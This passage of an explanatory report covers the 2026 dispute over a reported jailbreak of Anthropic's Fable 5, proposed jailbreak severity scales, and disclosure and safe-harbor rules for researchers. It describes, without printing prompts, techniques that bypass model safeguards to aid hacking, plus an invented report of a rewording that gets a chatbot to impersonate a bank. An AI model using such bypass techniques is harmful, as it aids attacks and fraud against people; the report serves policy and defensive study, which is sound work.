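| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report |
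| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
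| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Willison (2026), an outsider, timed the shutdown with a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally raised the finding with White House officials, PBS reported. At least five other companies also called the administration. It isn't clear what they had found. CNAS says researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If all six companies were reporting the same finding, the extra calls added little evidence, though getting six in one night probably made the finding seem more urgent.

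Amazon's reason for testing the model is also uncertain. A source suggested to Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. If so, Amazon's report was closer to a commissioned test result than to an unsolicited warning.

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to CNAS.

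Export controls were a poor fit for the reported problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards would not have given anyone access to Mythos 5. The White House may have included Mythos 5 for another reason. A source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to that model. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

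### The administration's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the administration's side in a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way past the safeguards separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

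The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Sacks denied that such a bypass could be minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the directive contained no details. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the technique had uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness of this size, no leading developer could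 release a new one.

Anthropic later published more of its comparison, which found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two sides disagree on whether Anthropic refused to help. Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, while the source at Anthropic said the company received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that doesn't know what it should fix can easily seem uncooperative. But Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, so at some point that day he knew roughly what Amazon had found and disagreed that it was serious.

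The administration judged severity by the abilities behind the safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what the technique had produced. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but the same technique might also uncover harder ones.

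Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Testers could have settled the question by using the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't, and seeing whether Fable 5 found them.

### What outside experts said

Anthropic showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Willison quotes an Atlantic article reporting that Anthropic was not paying her. She also serves on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

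Her account is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, everything they got Fable 5 to do was ordinary defensive work. They needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a patch works. She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

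Moussouris described scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic described code that demonstrates an exploit. They may well have meant the same thing, because programmers often test a patch by attacking the flaw and checking that the attack fails. The same script will work as an attack on an unpatched computer.

The report is also weak evidence that Fable 5 would reveal dangerous new flaws, because the publicly known flaws in the test may have appeared in the model's training data, and the planted flaws may be simpler than those that survive for years in real software. But the report doesn't rule out that possibility. Moussouris was a single reader whom Anthropic had chosen, and other experts couldn't check her interpretation against the report.

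Many security professionals objected to the order anyway. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted over 100. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws, and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* also asks for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

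Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are weak evidence about the jailbreak itself. They are better evidence about the harm from losing the model and the abilities of its competitors, which many of the signatories used every day. The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some AI exports might need restrictions but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for testing and approving models. Anthropic similarly supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, but objected that this order had not followed one.

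### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior safety staff to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, according to an Axios report that Willison summarised. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an "attitude fix" might resolve the dispute by making officials feel less dismissed. Miami Herald (2026), citing Politico, reported that by 18 June the White House and Anthropic were drafting a shared framework for judging such risks.

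Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an offender can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance of getting through:

- Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a 99% block rate = 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%
- Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a 99.9% block rate = 1 − 0.999^100 = 10%

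Real attempts aren't independent, and an account that triggers a classifier dozens of times should attract attention. Anthropic also said any answers that got through would lack the detail an attacker needs.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as broken two weeks earlier. Lutnick was less specific in a public statement quoted by Enterprise AI World, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

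Tom's Hardware pointed out that the repair, a classifier, recognises the reported technique but leaves the model's underlying ability in place, so a different technique might still work. OpenAI's fix for popular jailbreaks in November 2023 had the same limitation.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that it hurt the organisations that most need help, because few of them will qualify for Mythos. She added that other US developers were now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders. If she and Anthropic are right about the report, the warning's main lasting effect was to make a useful tool worse for defenders.

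The finder's reputation seems to have mattered a lot. Pliny's claims were public, and CyberScoop reports that an unnamed researcher's jailbreak claim had also alarmed officials, but the order came the day after Amazon called. A trusted source is a good reason to read a report first, but a much poorer guide to whether the weakness it describes is serious.

Most finders have the opposite difficulty. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that even though FAR.AI has personal contacts at the laboratories, the laboratories dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act. An agreed measure of severity would help finders in this position, and might also have slowed the officials down.

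### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and scores them on four axes:

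| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
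| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking. The score falls if only a few of the model's suggestions work and it takes an expert to pick them out. Ease of weaponization instead depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could produce expert-level attacks but require a very skilled prompter, or it could work for anyone but produce only what a beginner's textbook contains.

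Scoring has three steps:

1. The reviewer scores capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or informational.
2. Otherwise the reviewer scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores. The total determines a provisional level from 0 to 4.
3. The reviewer may raise the level but can't lower it.

CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer might raise the level if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A single output could also justify a higher level. For example, a clumsy technique that works only once would still be an emergency if it revealed an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use.

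The rule about zero capability gain keeps harmless jailbreaks from getting high scores. A prompt might be easy to find online, work every time and unlock a hundred kinds of request, but produce only what is already in free tutorials. Its high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability would make it look serious if they were simply added up, but under Anthropic's rule it is CJS-0. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft's appendix has examples at both extremes. A public prompt that turns off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a standard tutorial example of attacking a database is CJS-0.

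### How the Log4Shell score falls to zero

Capability gain depends on which other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of applications contain. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could. The attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers, so capability gain would be high, and the jailbreak would receive a high severity level. Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same output. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero, and the reviewer stops there and scores the jailbreak CJS-0.

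This is a sensible way to measure the danger a jailbreak adds, but scores can go out of date. A laboratory might give a jailbreak a high score in January and find by June that free models can do the same work. A score can also be too low. If a technique has been tried only on old flaws, its score of zero applies only to those results, and the same technique might later reveal a new flaw.

If reviewers score Amazon's report on what the researchers obtained, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the capability gain is zero and the report is CJS-0. If they score it on what the technique could obtain from Fable 5, they first need to test the technique on harder flaws. The scale would have directed Sacks and Anthropic to a question that testers could answer, though it would not have ended their argument.

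Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 depend on the same comparison. The classifiers are supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and Anthropic classes searches for easier flaws as low-risk. But a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows which kind of flaw the search will find. This is one reason the safety margin catches so much legitimate work.

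### Objections to the scale

Comparing a jailbroken model with other models is a problem if those models have weak safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a jailbroken competitor counts as an available tool, one company's weak safeguards could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in other companies' models. Each company could then truthfully report that jailbreaks of its own models added little, even though the models together gave attackers a great deal of help.

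An older scoring system treats spread across companies in the opposite way. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, uses the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* to rate jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

- Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

A technique that works on every vendor and model tested gets 4 points for that alone, whatever it produces. That makes sense for a bounty programme that has to rank techniques and warn several companies at once. Anthropic's scale better measures how much a particular jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Converting one score into the other would be a mistake.

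A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if its finder reports it privately and keeps it secret, but gets the full score if the finder posts it on X the next morning. Posting it does increase the risk, because more people can use the technique. But if a laboratory deals with high scores first, a finder who keeps the jailbreak secret may wait longer for a fix than one who publishes, which weakens the case for coordinated disclosure. The low score is also accurate only if nobody else discovers the same jailbreak. A laboratory could avoid much of this problem by setting its deadlines according to how severe the jailbreak would be if it leaked.

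Anthropic, the scale's main author, also has an interest in the results, because it would be scoring jailbreaks of its own products and a lower score means less pressure to withdraw a model. It had spent June arguing that Amazon's finding didn't matter because weaker models could reproduce it, and the rule about zero capability gain makes that argument part of the scoring. The rule is still reasonable, and reviewers can't lower a score once they have calculated it. But the scores depend heavily on who chooses the comparison models and runs the tests.

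Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares this to letting software vendors maintain their own system for scoring flaws. It recommends moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, and so also has a stake in the recommendation. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

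The newsletter also objects that the scale's four axes don't cover where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS had a similar weakness. For years US government agencies used its scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The government has since replaced them for this purpose with a method that includes more of the context.

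Anthropic's four axes also don't measure whether attackers are using a jailbreak, although its description of the most severe cases mentions one already in use against power grids or banks. Criminal use is important evidence of a jailbreak's severity, but the formula has no obvious place for it, so a reviewer would have to account for it by raising the final level.

### A government process for jailbreak reports

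CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, and most of them resemble Anthropic's:

| CNAS | What it covers | Closest axis in Anthropic's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task by an AI agent | None |
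| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting material is, and whether it was already available | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one bad answer may fail when an agent has to carry out fifty steps, and many serious cyberattacks need a long series of steps. The CNAS proposal also covers biological and chemical weapons, while Anthropic's scale covers only hacking. But CNAS offers no formula and no rule for stopping, so two officials using its axes could more easily reach different conclusions.

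The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for judging jailbreak reports. For each report, they would reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, and test it on other companies' models. They would then assess its severity, share the results within the government and decide when it was safe to publish. The two agencies would also meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

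The response would depend on how severe the jailbreak is. The mildest is to fix that one jailbreak. Stronger responses are to redesign the safeguards, require users to prove their identity and, strongest of all, cut off public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping hospitals or utilities improve their security if a jailbreak had enabled many more people to attack them. In June the government demanded either a fix or a withdrawal, then imposed controls that cut off everyone, before it had publicly established how serious the jailbreak was.

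Reproducing a jailbreak and testing it on other models can be quick. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. An independent tester with access to both models could probably have checked this over the weekend. If officials feared an immediate attack, they could have used a temporary measure in the meantime. Testing whether the technique worked on harder flaws would have taken longer.

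Officials will probably need such a process again. CNAS points to an automated method for refining attacks on a model using only the model's responses, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. If every such discovery could lead to an emergency order, companies would have a strong reason to discourage outsiders from looking for jailbreaks.

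A public office would give someone like Pliny a way to reach the government without knowing a chief executive. It would also attract AI-written reports, so it would need the same automatic testing as a laboratory. Government reviewers also have interests of their own. The NSA, which collects intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, might find some jailbreaks useful. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Warner questioned whether security concerns were really behind the order. Publishing the criteria and a short account of each decision would make such suspicions easier to test.

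### What has changed since July

Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let officials test the new safeguards. Anthropic set no deadlines for less severe reports in these commitments, and didn't mention rewards in either of its announcements of the programme.

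The programme's scope is narrow. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking, so someone who finds an easy way to make Fable 5 run a romance scam would probably have to report it elsewhere. The programme is also for jailbreak reports and doesn't mention sightings, so it has the same gap as the bounties.

The US government has since created two schemes for related problems. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that validates reports of software flaws and decides which are most urgent, according to Moussouris. It handles flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, including any found with AI's help, but not jailbreaks of AI models. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced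 models can hack. Such tests could give officials a better idea of what a model could do without its safeguards before someone reports a jailbreak.

On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. A common scale would let a finder describe a jailbreak to several companies in the same terms, but AI companies would still write the rules for rating weaknesses in their own models.

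## Disclosure rules and legal protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI model have to work out whom to tell, how long to wait before going public, and whether testing the model could get them banned or sued. AI companies have borrowed many of software security's long-standing customs for reporting flaws, but these don't always suit AI.

### How disclosure works for software flaws

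The most recent official advice is in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. Coordinated disclosure normally goes like this:

1. The finder reads the company's disclosure policy, which explains what people may test and how. They then report the flaw privately, either to the company or through an intermediary such as CISA.
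2. The company acknowledges the report within a set time, such as two or three business days.
3. Staff assess how serious the flaw is, fix it and look for similar ones. Ideally the finder checks that the fix works.
4. The two sides keep the flaw secret until a deadline, which they can move if the fix needs more testing.
5. The company publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and often credits the finder.

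The deadline gives the finder some influence, since without one a company could put off the fix for as long as the finder stayed quiet. The agencies also warn companies against keeping flaws secret for long, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. They advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements, and against fixing flaws without telling customers, who are then less likely to install the fix.

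Many arrangements for reporting jailbreaks seem weak by the standard of this advice. The agencies want disclosure programmes to be open to everyone and separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report. Google directs people who find jailbreaks to its in-product feedback tools, and the main jailbreak bounties screen applicants and require confidentiality. The agencies were writing about software, so these companies aren't breaking any rule, but the same reasons apply to jailbreaks.

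### Why the process fits AI badly

The same attack technique often works on several companies' models, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. If the person who finds it tells only one company, the others stay exposed, and that company's published fix may alert attackers to a technique that still works elsewhere. Each AI developer has to work out its own defence, whereas the maintainers of shared software can usually write one patch for everyone, even when a flaw affects hundreds of companies.

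Disclosure deadlines also assume that a fix exists. In conventional software, a programmer can often stop an attack by correcting the faulty code. OpenAI's 2023 fix for popular jailbreaks still let through many reworded versions, so a company and the person who reported a jailbreak could reasonably disagree about whether it was fixed. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a test in advance, for example that the original prompt and 50 rewordings must each fail at least 99 times in 100. Such a test wouldn't help with an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

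Misuse of an AI system may not involve a flaw in the system. Suppose an analyst finds a scammer using a chatbot to write friendly messages to pensioners. Each message might be harmless by itself, and the chatbot may have had no reason to refuse. The company can close the account, but it has nothing to patch and no reason to wait for a disclosure deadline. Publishing the finding immediately could help potential victims, but it could also prompt the scammer to destroy evidence. If the analyst names the wrong person, a later correction may not repair the damage.

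### A standard report and a shared centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, March 2025) proposes three changes to adapt the disclosure of software flaws to AI. People who find flaws would submit standard reports. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report on to every developer the flaw affects.

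Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* has 34 co-authors from universities, AI companies, non-profits and security firms. Some worked for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting platforms. The paper recommends both platforms by name, so the two firms stood to gain if developers took the advice. Even so, the paper fairly criticizes many developers for offering only an email address, which makes it hard for a finder to stay anonymous while discussing a fix and hard for staff to sort reports.

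Under their proposal, a flaw report identifies the system and gives the times of the tests. It describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates and adds tags that help staff set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers appear. The finder would sensibly add results from other models and a proposed date for publication. Here is an invented example:

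| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | ExampleChat 4, free web version, default settings |
| Time of tests | 3 March 2026, 14:00–18:00 UTC |
| Flaw | The chatbot refuses to write a text message that impersonates a bank, but writes one after a certain rewording |
| How to reproduce | Exact prompts sent separately through the company's secure form; each attempt used a new conversation |
| Frequency | 34 of 100 attempts with the rewording; 1 of 100 without it |
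| Policy violated | The company's ban on helping with fraud |
| Other systems | 12 of 100 attempts succeeded on one competitor's chatbot |
| Known harm | None; the finder has not seen anyone use the technique |
| Tags | Fraud, jailbreak, transferable |
| Contact and timing | Pseudonym supplied; finder proposes to publish a description, without the prompts, after 45 days |

The frequency matters because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single screenshot can't show whether a jailbreak works every time or once in a thousand attempts. If the 100 attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably between 25% and 44%. The attempts without the rewording matter too, because a model may answer with no jailbreak at all, as GPT-3.5 often did for Shen and colleagues, and a finder who skipped this comparison could easily credit the jailbreak for an answer the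 model would have given anyway.

The form would need different information if somebody had already used the technique to defraud people. Longpre and colleagues call a flaw that has caused harm an incident, and note that the relevant details depend on whether there was harm or a malicious actor. In this case, the company would want the scam messages, their dates, the website they linked to and the reason for thinking its chatbot wrote them.

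The centre would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, which might include developers, businesses that build apps on their models, websites that host models and government agencies. It would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws secret, handle requests for more time and eventually inform the public. A volunteer would not have to find a contact at ten companies and negotiate with each one.

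But telling more companies also creates more chances for a leak, as CISA and its partners warn. Suppose that each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak before the deadline:

- Chance of a leak with 3 companies = 1 − 0.98^3 = 6%
- Chance of a leak with 20 companies = 1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

The centre could reduce this risk by testing a jailbreak itself and sending the full prompt only to developers whose models it works on. It would need access to many models and enough staff to run the tests, and it would receive large numbers of AI-written reports, as any open queue would. A standard form would make those reports easier to sort, but an AI model can also fill in the form with invented success rates.

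In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (April 2025), Appel said the team was building a website for submitting reports and was discussing a trial of the centre with partners. Longpre warned that the proposal "can't just be a framework on paper".

### The legal risks of testing a model

Getting a chatbot to produce forbidden material usually breaks the developer's terms of service, whatever the user's motive. The terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel argue that a broad reading of such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws. Even using a script to send the 100 prompts in the invented report could violate a ban on automated use.

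The most likely punishment for outside researchers is losing their accounts, which prevents them from finishing tests or checking whether a fix works. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening account bans. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost access at many companies and that some also feared hurting their chances of being hired there. A review of company policies, reported in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

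Criminal prosecution is a more serious but probably less common risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Typing prompts into one's own account is very different from breaking into a server, but the risk grows if a researcher gets an AI agent to open another customer's files or returns under a false name after a ban.

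US copyright law can also restrict this research, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress reviews exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed an exemption for good-faith security research but rejected a new one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, came largely from companies' control of their own services rather than from copyright law.

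### What a safe harbor promises

Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* distinguishes two kinds of protection. A company offering a legal safe harbor promises not to sue researchers, while one offering a technical safe harbor promises not to penalise them under its terms of service, for example by closing their accounts. In return, researchers must protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm. The company must keep its promise even if the findings embarrass it.

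CISA and its partners offer companies sample wording for legal protection for researchers. In it, the company promises to "consider your research to be authorized" if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow its policy. That promise matters because hacking laws depend on whether the person had authorisation. The company also promises not to take legal action and to make the authorisation known if someone else does. The sample includes no promise about accounts, so a company could adopt it word for word and still ban the researcher.

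In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party pursues claims over authorised work. How much the exemptions protect researchers from losing their accounts depends on how each company applies them.

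The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a travel company adopts it and runs a booking assistant on another developer's model. A hunter who jailbreaks the assistant is protected by the travel company's promise, but the model's developer has promised nothing and could still take action. Many AI products combine several companies' systems, so this gap could affect a lot of research.

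A safe harbor also can't bind people outside the agreement, such as a prosecutor or a customer whose data the test exposed. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* adds that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach. A clear statement that the company authorised the research may help distinguish a test from a breach.

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can look for one before starting. CyberScoop identified no AI developer that had adopted the framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

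Anthropic's disclosure policy allows researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. The company supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI commissions much of its outside testing from people it has vetted. These testers have clear permission, but the arrangement does little for a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by accident.

### Law in the United States, the European Union and Britain

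In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy gives more protection to people who look for ordinary security flaws than to those who study whether a chatbot gives racist answers or helps with fraud. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, who co-wrote the Longpre proposals, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

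The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. It doesn't mention good-faith research. The order doesn't necessarily endanger researchers, since it applies to access that is already illegal, but it makes a company's written permission more important for anyone who tests systems with AI agents.

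The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places reporting duties on manufacturers, not on the people who find flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. They send the notices to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time, through a single platform, according to ComplexDiscovery.

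A volunteer's report can start this clock, because it may be how the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw's exploitation. The report must contain reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a proof of concept alone isn't enough. It is less clear how the Act applies to AI misuse. It covers hardware and software products, so a chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it, and regulators have yet to settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act.

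From December 2027, when the rest of the Act applies, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy. That should give finders in Europe a clearer place to send reports, but the Act doesn't give them a general defence against prosecution.

In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would amend the Computer Misuse Act to create a legal defence for people who responsibly find and disclose vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. By May 2026 the reform was part of a national security bill. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

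The Record also raised chartered status, a professional accreditation, and the National Cyber Security Centre declined to say how many of its own staff hold it. A defence that depended on accreditation would exclude most of the hobbyists and part-time bug hunters who report flaws. Campaigners want a broader public-interest defence. One supporter told Computer Weekly that hostile actors already use AI to find flaws, so laws that deter British defenders from doing the same increase the attackers' advantage.

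### The US clearinghouse

The June executive order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that launched on 14 July. Like the centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed, it collects reports and sends them to the organisations that can act on them, but it doesn't handle jailbreaks.

Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The university's security team also accepts reports under a pseudonym. In its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the CERT Coordination Center asks for the product and version, a description of the flaw, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tools the finder used. The team shares the finder's contact details with the software's maker unless told otherwise. CISA has since launched its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, and said that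 from 17 November it would act only on reports submitted there.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government had oversold Gold Eagle, its AI-powered clearinghouse, but that it could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Industry has built similar programmes, including Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that decentralised disclosure works better than a slow government clearinghouse, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave its partners direct access to Mythos.

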